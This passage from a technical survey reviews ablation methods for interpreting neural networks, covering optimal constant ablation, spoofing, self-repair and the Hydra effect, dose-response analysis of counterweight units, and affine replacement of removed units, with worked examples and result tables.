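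Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along the network. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Independent resampling creates this second kind of anomaly, which is one of the hardest to detect.

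Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The figure was about 30 percent in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for an optimised swap that Liu and Chen had barred from using the direction that normally carries the answer. Neither Liu and Chen nor Grant and colleagues measured zero or mean ablation directly, and the interventions they studied mostly changed one position in one layer. A circuit test that replaces most of a model's heads at once can create unnatural combinations in many more ways.

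## Choosing the constant that harms the model least

An experimenter can insert constants other than zero and the mean. Li and Janson proposed searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least, a method they call optimal ablation. They want to know how well the model could have performed on the task without the unit under study. For that purpose, they argue, an experimenter who inserts a needlessly harmful value is measuring the wrong thing.

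### The ablation loss gap

Li and Janson measure a unit's importance by its ablation loss gap, which is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's loss. They usually define loss as the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The intact model's loss is then zero, so the gap is the average divergence the ablation causes.

The experimenter may change only the unit's value and must use a total ablation, which computes M(X, A) for a constant or random value A that is statistically independent of the input X. Optimal ablation uses the constant

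a* = argminₐ E[KL(M(X) ‖ M(X, a))],

that is, the value of a for which the average divergence over the task's inputs is smallest.

Suppose that the unit u alone determines a model's answer, and that u is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. The odds of "yes" are 1 to 9 when u is 2, and each increase of 1 in u multiplies them by 9, so they are 9 to 1 when u is 4. Setting u to 3 makes the odds even and gives a loss of 0.37 nats on every input. Setting it to 2 gives no loss on half of the inputs and a loss of 1.76 nats on the others, an average of 0.88, and setting it to 4 gives the same average. Setting it to 0 lowers the odds to 1 to 729 and gives an average loss of 2.97 nats. The best constant is 3, which in this symmetrical case is also the mean.

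No total ablation can have a smaller gap than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter fixes the unit at a. If the experimenter instead draws the replacement at random, as in resample ablation, the draw is independent of the input. The runs that receive a particular value a therefore contain the same mix of inputs as the whole dataset, and their average loss is g(a). The loss over all runs is an average of g over the values drawn, so it cannot be lower than g(a*), the smallest value of g. In the example, resampling gives the average of g(2) and g(4), which is 0.88, while g(3) is 0.37.

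The proof fails if the replacement depends on the input. For example, the earlier affine rule u = 1 + v has a gap of zero because v passes on information that a total ablation must remove.

Choosing the best constant reduces to mean ablation when the later layers respond linearly to the unit and the loss is squared error, as the error formula in the previous section implies. Li and Janson present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks, where the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

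### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a model's predictions. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the retained units and put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

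In the example, a model that has lost the information in u should be unsure and give even odds. If resampling sets u to 4 when it should be 2, the model is instead confident of the wrong answer. The best constant causes a loss of 0.37, and resampling causes 0.88. Neither replacement contains any information about the input, so missing information cannot explain the difference of 0.51. Li and Janson attribute any such excess entirely to spoofing.

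This reasoning is sound, but the optimal gap still does not measure deletion alone. Some units may have no value that is neutral for later layers. If every value of u pushed the model towards some definite answer, even the best constant would bias its output, and Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain for this reason. The optimal gap can therefore overstate the harm from losing the unit's information. It can also understate how much the original model used the unit, if the constant happens to let the model reach the answer another way.

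### Training the constant

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the unit's mean on the task. On each small batch of inputs, they run the intact and ablated models, compute the divergence between their predictions, and move the constant slightly in the direction that reduces the divergence. The model's weights stay fixed. Engineers who prune networks had sometimes replaced a removed block with a trained bias, though not to measure the block's importance.

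For an attention head, the constant is a list of numbers, and Li and Janson restrict it to values the head can output. When they ablate one component at a time, they train a separate constant for each token position, up to the length of the shortest prompt. For circuits, they use the same constant at every position. They also give each component one constant for all its outgoing connections, because separate constants would multiply the number of trained parameters and might add to what the model can compute.

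The constants depend on which other units are removed, so a researcher must train them again for each circuit. This rules out search algorithms that test one removal after another, because each test would need its own training run.

### Single components

In their first experiment, Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 neuron blocks in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They compared the results with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a partner prompt that differs from the original only in its names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods, because the two prompts share most of their words and the replacement therefore rarely conflicts with the retained units. The ablation is only partial, since the replacement still carries information about the shared words.

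| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the typical component, at least two thirds of the gap under zero, mean or resample ablation was excess. The optimal constants also ranked the components in nearly the same order as the counterfactual values did, without needing partner prompts, which are hard to construct for many tasks. To study the word "not", for instance, a researcher would have to compare sentences of different lengths, so every later position would receive a value from the wrong word.

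In slides for a conference talk, Li and Janson also argued from this comparison that most of the loss from counterfactual ablation must come from spoofing, because it removes less information than a constant but produces a higher loss. The average gaps support this, at 0.0296 for counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 for the optimal constant, but the medians do not, because the optimal gap was 89 percent of the counterfactual one for the typical component. A minority of components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for most of the difference between the averages.

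### Circuits

Li and Janson then looked for circuits on the indirect object task and on Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. They divided the model into 32,491 connections and searched for small sets that could reproduce its predictions when constants replaced the rest.

Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, estimates the probability that each connection belongs in the circuit. On each run it keeps some connections intact, ablates others, and gives a few a random blend of the original and replacement values. The gradient with respect to the blend shows whether more of the original signal would reduce the loss, and the method adjusts the probability accordingly. It trains the constants at the same time, but only on fully ablated connections, because the best value for blending with a signal differs from the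 best value for replacing it. For every kind of ablation, this search found circuits with a better trade-off between size and loss than earlier algorithms.

On the indirect object task, the best circuit with 1,000 connections under optimal ablation had a gap 32 percent lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling.

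Li and Janson also scored the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size cut the manual circuit's gap by 29 percent for indirect objects and 42 percent for Greater-Than. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the manual ones cut it by 84 to 85 percent for indirect objects and 70 to 84 percent for Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that this favours their method, because the manual circuits came from careful study and probably contain the important parts, so a measure that scores them far below the optimum is probably penalising them for spoofing. This is plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right, which is one of the things a circuit test is supposed to establish.

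### Factual recall

The third experiment used causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model retrieves facts. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experimenter corrupts the words "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely, and then restores the original value of one component. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the component carried information about the subject.

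Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, the vectors that represent its words at the start of the network. Li and Janson replaced those embeddings with a trained constant. They trained the constant on 60 percent of their prompts and tested both methods on the other 40 percent, where the intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6 percent. Noise reduced this probability to 12.3 percent and the constant reduced it to 8.7 percent, so the constant removed more of the information.

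The trained constants also showed more clearly than noise where the information went. When Li and Janson restored attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word, the model recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 percent for any such group with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. The higher peak is partly due to the design, because Li and Janson trained each constant to make the model as accurate as possible once the component was restored. But the same training would also have raised the figures for the middle layers, so their fall to nearly zero is the more convincing result.

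Replacing noise with the constant also weakens Meng and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the last word of the subject is a special site where neuron blocks process the fact. With noise, restoring groups of five blocks at that word alone recovered 19.3 percent, more than half of the 33.8 percent recovered by restoring them at every word of the subject. With the constant, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 percent, which suggests that the subject's earlier words matter more than they appeared to in the noise experiments.

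### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The tuned lens is a common tool for estimating what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It multiplies the residual stream at that layer by a trained matrix and adds a trained constant to estimate the residual stream at the final layer. In effect, it replaces the layers in between with an affine function.

Li and Janson's alternative, the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, replaces only the later attention layers, with one trained constant per layer at the last word. The last word then receives no more information from earlier words, but the neuron blocks continue to process what is already there. In GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens's divergence from the model's final prediction fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. The OCA lens also has far fewer trained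 numbers than the tuned lens, so its advantage must come from the neuron blocks it leaves running.

A tuned lens could predict accurately by using a feature that merely correlates with information the model will collect later, so its accuracy doesn't show that it uses the intermediate activations as the model does. Li and Janson therefore removed individual directions from the residual stream and compared the effect on each lens with the effect on the model. At every layer, the OCA lens matched the model more closely than the tuned lens did, in both the size and the direction of the changes.

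Language models sometimes classify text more accurately at an intermediate layer than at the output, especially when the prompt contains wrongly labelled examples. In a test on 15 datasets, this advantage was larger with the OCA lens than with the tuned lens on 12 datasets when the examples were correct and on 11 when they were wrong. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics with correct examples, the improvement over the model's own output was 18.0 percentage points with the OCA lens and 2.9 with the tuned lens.

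### Small gaps and abnormal activations

Gradient descent selects the constant only for its effect on the output, so the result can be far from the values that the unit normally takes. In the earlier example, where two later neurons compute ReLU(u − 2) and ReLU(u − 3), setting u to its mean produced a signal that no ordinary input produces. The best constants in that example include 2, 4 and every number below 2, such as 0 or −50, and all of them give the same loss.

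That case is harmless, since both neurons are silent at −50 just as they are at 2. A slightly different network shows how a constant can also hide what a unit does. Suppose the model's score is

u + ReLU(v − 2u − 10),

where v is again 1 when u is 2, and 3 when u is 4. The ReLU term is 0 on both kinds of input, so the score is simply u, and v has no influence. Now fix u at −11. The ReLU term becomes v + 12 and the score becomes v + 1, which is 2 or 4, exactly as before. The gap is zero, and an experimenter would conclude that the model does not need u. Yet u produced the entire score in the original network, and the ablated one gets the right answer through a neuron that is never active on ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention would expose the difference, because swapping v between inputs changes the ablated model's score but not the original's.

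Li and Janson anticipated objections of this sort. They argue first that requiring normal activations is too strict, because the values of a network's units depend so closely on one another that almost any intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally. In their view, later layers only need to treat the replacement as equivalent to the original value. They add that the requirement is also too lenient, since a natural value from the wrong input can still lead the model to a wrong output. Both points are fair, and the first fits Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and harmful divergence. But a low loss cannot establish that later layers treated the value as equivalent, because the loss is also low when they produce the same output through a different computation.

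In the second reply, Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a trained network would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms that could perform them.

Li and Janson also checked whether trained constants could make almost any circuit work. Giving every component of GPT-2 Small a constant requires up to about 19,000 trained numbers, which might be enough to effectively retrain the model for the task. They drew random circuits of about the same size as the ones their search had found and trained constants for both. On the indirect object task, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the selected circuit. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03. They trained for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but a smaller test suggested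 that more training would not have improved the random circuits much.

This is good evidence that constants cannot make an arbitrary circuit produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about dormant routes, because the search selected the successful circuits and their constants together and could have favoured connections that work well with unusual values. The random circuits also did much better on the indirect object task with trained constants than with means, which gave a loss of 4.53. That improvement could come from reduced spoofing or from constants that supply part of the answer, for example by making names more likely in general.

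Researchers disagree about how often optimisation finds dormant routes in real models. Liu and Chen trace the disagreement to Makelov and colleagues, who constructed an intervention that succeeded through such a route, and to Wu and colleagues, who debated how common these cases are in practice. Liu and Chen themselves found that such routes were rare in GPT-2 and Pythia but common for the optimised swap in Qwen. That swap resembles optimal ablation because, in both, the usual source of information is missing and an optimiser selects whatever restores the output.

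One could try to avoid the problem by training the model to treat some value as neutral. Dropout does this by setting random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson object that dropout also teaches the network to spread each computation over many units, which makes the model harder to separate into parts. A less drastic option would be to penalise constants far from natural activations, as Grant and colleagues do for other interventions. This would exclude −11 in the example above but leave a somewhat larger gap.

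### Whether the constants preserve the model's mistakes

A circuit can also have a small average loss because it does well on common inputs, even if it does badly on rare ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by counting how many of a model's own errors its circuits reproduce. They used GPT-2 Small, which chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. They ran the manual circuit and circuits from three automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning), replacing removed units with means, values from paired prompts, or constants trained to minimise KL divergence from the full model. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced, and the second is the percentage of the model's correct answers.

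| Circuit | Means | Paired prompts | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 15.2 / 99.5 | 40.6 / 91.2 | 10.0 / 100.0 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 11.8 / 97.3 | 24.8 / 91.5 | 8.1 / 99.7 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 11.4 / 98.3 | 17.6 / 93.7 | 15.2 / 99.2 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 41.7 / 99.1 | 51.4 / 97.8 | 44.0 / 99.8 |

With optimal constants, the manual circuit recovered about 91 percent of the model's preference for the correct name on the usual faithfulness scale. It reproduced almost all of GPT-2 Small's correct answers but only a tenth of its errors, and answered correctly on the remaining prompts that the model got wrong. Measuring loss against the model's own predictions should prevent a circuit from scoring better by outperforming the model, but this works less well when the loss is averaged over prompts and errors are rare. The model was wrong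 on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to fit the constants, so a constant that improves the match on the other 99 percent can lower the average loss even if the circuit no longer reproduces the model's errors.

Paired prompts reproduced more of the model's errors, but they also changed 2 to 9 percent of its correct answers. A circuit that picks the wrong name more often will match more of the model's errors by chance, so the higher error figures do not make paired prompts the better replacement. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that shifting a circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as their more elaborate adjustments to the replacement values.

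The choice of circuit mattered more than the choice of constant. Under optimal ablation, the large EAP-IG circuit reproduced four times as many errors as the manual one. In a separate test with mean ablation, adding heads at 63 positions to the manual circuit raised the share of the model's errors that it reproduced from 14 to 75 percent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. The heads that the manual circuit omits therefore carry information that sometimes pushes the model towards the wrong name, and no constant can supply that information because it varies from prompt to prompt.

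## Treating every replacement value as a dose

An ablation can also understate what a unit does, because later units often change their outputs in ways that partly compensate for its removal. This is called self-repair, and the backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad et al., October 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair is a reaction that was already at work before the ablation. To show this, it puts zeros, means and resampled values on a single scale.

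### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter resamples the layer's output and lets the later layers react.

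For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

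Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small had backup heads because it was trained with dropout. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

### Two mechanisms with the same result

We cannot always distinguish the two reactions by deleting a unit. Suppose a unit adds x to a logit, and x is normally 6. In one network, a later unit, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, always subtracts a third of x. In another network, a backup computes ReLU(2 − x), so it outputs 0 unless x is below 2.

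| x | Counterweight, −x/3 | Logit with counterweight | Backup, ReLU(2 − x) | Logit with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Setting x to 0 lowers the logit by 4 in both networks. Since the unit's direct contribution was 6, an experimenter would conclude in both cases that later units had repaired 2. But only the backup has started to do something new. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, and its output changes because the signal it was opposing is gone. Halving x distinguishes the two, since it changes the counterweight's output by 1 and leaves the backup's unchanged.

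### The dose axis

To make such partial changes comparable, Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint of a unit's values on the two prompts, and let D be its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the current one. Setting the unit to v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / D.

A dose of +1 gives the unit its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. A dose of 0 gives it the midpoint between the two, which carries no information about which prompt the model was given.

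Suppose a unit has the value 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 2.5, and D is −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one.

| Replacement | Dose on the true prompt | Dose on the false prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the opposite prompt | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| Dataset mean, here 2 | −0.33 | +0.33 |

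Setting the unit to zero on the true prompt moves it past the value it takes on the false prompt. The model therefore receives an exaggerated signal for the wrong answer, which is a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. On the false prompt, setting the unit to zero exaggerates the signal for the right answer.

Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, but it can be far from neutral for individual pairs because the formula divides by D, which can be small. If a unit is 2.6 on one prompt and 2.4 on the other, replacing it with a mean of 2 gives a dose of −5 on the first. The largest dose from mean ablation in Ahmad and colleagues' data was 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts gives a dose of roughly +1, which changes little, or −1, which reverses the signal, with about equal probability.

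The scale also applies to constants found by optimisation. In the earlier example where u is 2 or 4, the best constant, 3, is a dose of 0. The constant of −11, which left the output unchanged by activating a dormant neuron, is a dose of +14 on one input and −14 on the other. Only a replacement that varies with the input can keep the dose at +1 on both prompts, as the rule u = 1 + v does on ordinary inputs.

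### The true-or-false experiment

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model statements to label "True" or "False". They made each false statement by replacing the last part of a true one with another answer of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs it labeled correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

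They chose candidate units from the weights alone, looking for neurons and other directions whose output makes words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" more or less likely. One or two neurons in each model reliably supported the correct verdict on both kinds of statement, and these became the core. Setting the core to its value on the opposite prompt reduced the margin, summed over the two statements in a pair, by 52.7 percent in Llama, 53.9 percent in Gemma, 54.9 percent in Qwen and 56.6 percent in Mistral.

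Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core's share of the total effect, but the percentage depends on what the change is compared with. In Llama, the summed margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67. Swapping the entire prompt would have taken it to −7.78, so the core accounts for about 26 percent of the change from a complete swap. The figure for Mistral is 28 percent. Either way, this is a large effect for one or two neurons.

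The next step was to measure how each later unit r behaves at different doses:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the opposite prompt with its own core at the same dose, and record the value of r.
3. Return to the first prompt, keep the core at its dose, overwrite r with the recorded value and record the margin again.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first. A positive result means that r was supporting the correct verdict, and a negative result means that r was opposing it.

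Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the part of the contribution that comes from the core, and "own" is the part that r picks up by other routes. Counterweights have a negative slope. Units with a positive slope pass on the core's signal and are called relays.

For example, one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen has a fitted line of about −1.78 − 1.16λ on true statements, where λ is the dose. The neuron lowers the margin by 2.94 at the normal dose of +1, by 1.78 at 0, and by 0.62 at −1. It therefore opposes the verdict at every dose in the natural range, but less so as the core's signal weakens. An experimenter who compared only the doses +1 and −1 would see the margin improve by 2.3 and might mistake this for repair.

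A constant replacement gives the two prompts in a pair doses of equal size and opposite sign, so the line predicts that the γλ terms cancel when the contribution is averaged over both prompts. The average is then "own", whichever constant the experimenter chose. Under this account, zeros and means should release the same amount of opposition on average, and differ mainly on individual prompts or when a dose is too large for the straight line to apply.

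### How well a straight line fits

Of the 81 candidate units that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. These proportions do not show how common counterweights are in a whole model, because the researchers selected units with an obvious connection to words about truth.

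Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 percent (Mistral) and 91 percent (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements, and their median error was 9 percent of a unit's full range.

This test is better evidence that the response is gradual than that it is linear. The new doses lay between those used for fitting, so any smooth curve through the same points would have predicted the responses well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments had about a quarter. The curvature is real but small, and adding a quadratic term hardly changes the estimated slopes.

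Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten. Only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines past that point, so the law applies to the range between the values that a unit takes on the two prompts. The Qwen neuron supports the correct verdict only at doses that no natural prompt produces. Across the four models, the contributions of 53 units changed sign somewhere on the scale, 32 of them only beyond −1.

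Two further results suggest that the slopes come from the trained networks rather than the experiment. In the units that Ahmad and colleagues compared, the base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, reacted to the dose in the same way. Slopes also tended to be steeper in later units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output weights, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This match doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicts the slope.

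### The IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues then studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the units and named their roles. They used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Two name movers in layer 9 were the core, and ten heads of the published circuit were in later layers, where changes to the core could affect them.

Seven of the ten followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Five of these were heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. McDougall and colleagues had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so weakening the name movers gives it less to suppress.

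The response of the other negative name mover, head 10 in layer 11, was curved. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that this head responded to the core mainly through head 7, and tested this by setting head 7 to the same dose as the core. The response became almost straight, and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. An intermediate unit that is free to change may therefore hide a simple dose-response relationship.

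Mean ablation of the two name movers had a median dose close to 0, as expected. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8 percent of prompt pairs for one name mover and 40 percent for the other.

The IOI evidence is less secure than the evidence from the main experiment. The measurement at the normal dose carries over a third of the weight in these fits. Without it, two of the later heads no longer have a reliable slope, and one earlier head appears to have a reliable slope even though the core cannot influence it.

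### Standing opposition and its limits

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a "standing coefficient". They argue that a counterweight opposes the core in the intact model, and that ablation removes this opposition rather than recruiting a spare part. They offer this as a single explanation for compensation, which Rushing and Nanda, in the most systematic earlier study, had found noisy and unlikely to have just one mechanism.

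Rushing and Nanda offered normalisation as part of the explanation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a large output can shrink the stream, and every remaining contribution then grows even if no other unit changes its output. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that this rescaling could account for at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked. It also could not turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. However, they swapped values rather than deleting them, and they acknowledge that their calculation does not apply to deletion.

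The claim of a single explanation goes further than the evidence. The main experiment covers one task, with the answer read at one token. The account of ordinary ablation is derived from lines fitted to the chosen doses, and it is least certain for zeros, which can fall well outside the range where those lines hold. The method also needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers. With more than two possible answers, one dose no longer describes the intervention for every later unit.

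Ahmad and colleagues also state that their results do not rule out units that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only under ablation. The backup in the table above is such a unit. Ahmad and colleagues found 68 units that respond gradually, so standing opposition is common among the units they selected, but a model could contain both mechanisms.

### Conditional co-ablation

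Three months earlier, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had described self-repair as the awakening of dormant backups. Its method removes each candidate unit twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary units. The candidate's score is how much larger its effect is the second time. The effect is measured as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Half of this variance is approximately the KL divergence when the changes are small.

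A short proof shows why the second removal is needed. Let a model's score be q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary units are present and 0 when they are absent, and b is the value of a backup unit, here 1. In the intact model, the score is 1 whatever b is, so the backup looks like a useless unit. When the primary units are removed, the score equals b.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit, with the three name movers as the primary set. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best of the standard attribution methods they applied to the intact model. The choice of replacement value made little difference. The score stayed between 94 and 97 percent with zeros, means, resampled values or random noise of matching size, while ranking heads by ordinary single ablations scored between 60 and 75 percent. The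 intact model does contain information about which heads are backups, since ranking heads by how closely the size of their outputs varied with that of the name movers' outputs, with nothing removed, scored 93 percent.

The repair was substantial. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues also held the eight documented backups at their intact outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those heads accounts for part of the repair. Normalisation explains little of that change, because the backups kept about 81 percent of their growth in effect when the normalisation scale was fixed at its intact value. Gong and colleagues deleted the heads, so their result partly fills the gap left by Ahmad and colleagues.

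The measurements suggest that the backups, though described as dormant, always respond gradually to the name movers rather than switching on when the name movers are removed. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps and, at each step, measured how much the logit difference fell when they also removed a backup.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average fall from also removing a backup |
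|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The effect rises by almost the same amount at every step, with no flat stretch before a threshold. The backups' combined contribution was already 0.57 in the intact model and rose to 1.68 once the name movers were removed. These results are averages and totals over eight heads, so a few individual heads could still have thresholds. A straight line also does not rule out every kind of backup. The backup's share in Gong and colleagues' formula, 1 − q, would rise in a straight line if q fell gradually, but a backup of that kind would contribute nothing in the intact model, unlike the real ones.

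Results for the heads outside the documented backup group also support Ahmad and colleagues. In the intact model, the 133 heads that were neither name movers nor documented backups had a combined contribution of −0.77, which means that together they opposed the correct name. After the removal, their contribution was +0.39. This change of 1.16 is slightly larger than the backups' increase of 1.11. Gong and colleagues do not break the figure down by head, but when they ranked heads by the change in direct contribution, the top eight repeatedly included the negative name mover with the steepest slope in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. About half of the apparent repair therefore came from heads that no one had labelled as backups, and much of that half was probably a weakening of their opposition to the correct name.

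"Opposition" describes the backups less accurately, because they supported the correct name before the ablation and supported it more strongly afterwards. They resemble counterweights only in that their contribution grows as the name movers weaken. Two studies disagree about one of the backups, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues could not reliably distinguish its slope from zero in their main analysis, although they could with a different reference value. The studies removed different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently, which may explain the disagreement.

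## How a removed unit is rebuilt from the units that stay

A replacement can match a unit's normal values on different prompts only if it varies with the input. The rest of the unit's own layer is a convenient source of information about the input because the network computes it anyway. Asiaee (2026), in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, divides a layer into units to keep and units to replace. Each replaced unit receives either a constant or an affine replacement,

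â = β + Σₖ wₖaₖ,

where the sum runs over the unit's parents, a few of the retained units. The intercept β and the weights wₖ are numbers that the experimenter fits. The earlier rule u = 1 + v has this form, with one parent.

The goal is a smaller network that responds to interventions as the original does. Testing every possible reduction with interchange interventions would take too long, so the method uses a faster estimate, based on the loss, to choose replacements and uses interventions only to check the result.

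### Estimating the cost of a replacement

Suppose the unit's value on calibration input s is aₛ, and the replacement changes it by δₛ. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the resulting change in the loss on that input as

gₛδₛ + ½hₛδₛ².

Here gₛ is the gradient, the slope of the loss as the unit's value changes, and hₛ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The method looks for the replacement that minimizes the average of this expression over the calibration set.

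For a constant c, the change is δₛ = c − aₛ. Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives Σgₛ + Σhₛ(c − aₛ) = 0, so the best constant is

c* = Σhₛaₛ / Σhₛ − Σgₛ / Σhₛ.

The first term is the mean of u, weighted by curvature. If u is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, where the curvature is three times as high, this mean is (2 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3.5. The second term moves the constant in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradients average zero and the curvature is the same on every input, c* is the ordinary mean, which is 3 in this example.

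In the last hidden layer of a classifier, the gradient is the mean of the unit's outgoing weights under the model's class probabilities, minus the weight to the correct class. The curvature is the variance of the outgoing weights under the same probabilities. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, the curvature is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two weights. An undecided input, with p = 0.5, therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

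This weighting is reasonable for small changes, since a small change to a confident prediction hardly affects the loss, but it can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the correct class leads the other by 8 logits and a replacement puts it 2 behind. The quadratic estimate of the added loss is 0.02, but the actual increase is 2.13. Asiaee derives a bound on the approximation error, and this bound is small for units whose activations vary little. That is less reassuring when an experimenter replaces most of a layer at once, because the changes add up.

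The gradient term also depends on the correct answers, so it can pull a replacement away from the original value to improve accuracy. Li and Janson's loss would avoid this because it compares the ablated model with the intact one. The intact model matches itself perfectly, so the gradient of that loss is zero on every input. The curvature in the last hidden layer is the same for both losses.

### Fitting the weights and the intercept

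With parents, the experimenter has to fit several numbers at once. Let Φ be a table with one row per calibration input, containing the parents' values and a 1 for the intercept. Let θ be the list of unknown weights and the intercept, a the removed unit's values, g the gradients, and D a diagonal matrix of curvatures. The changes are then δ = Φθ − a, and setting the derivative of the estimated loss to zero gives the normal equations,

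(ΦᵀDΦ)θ = Φᵀ(Da − g).

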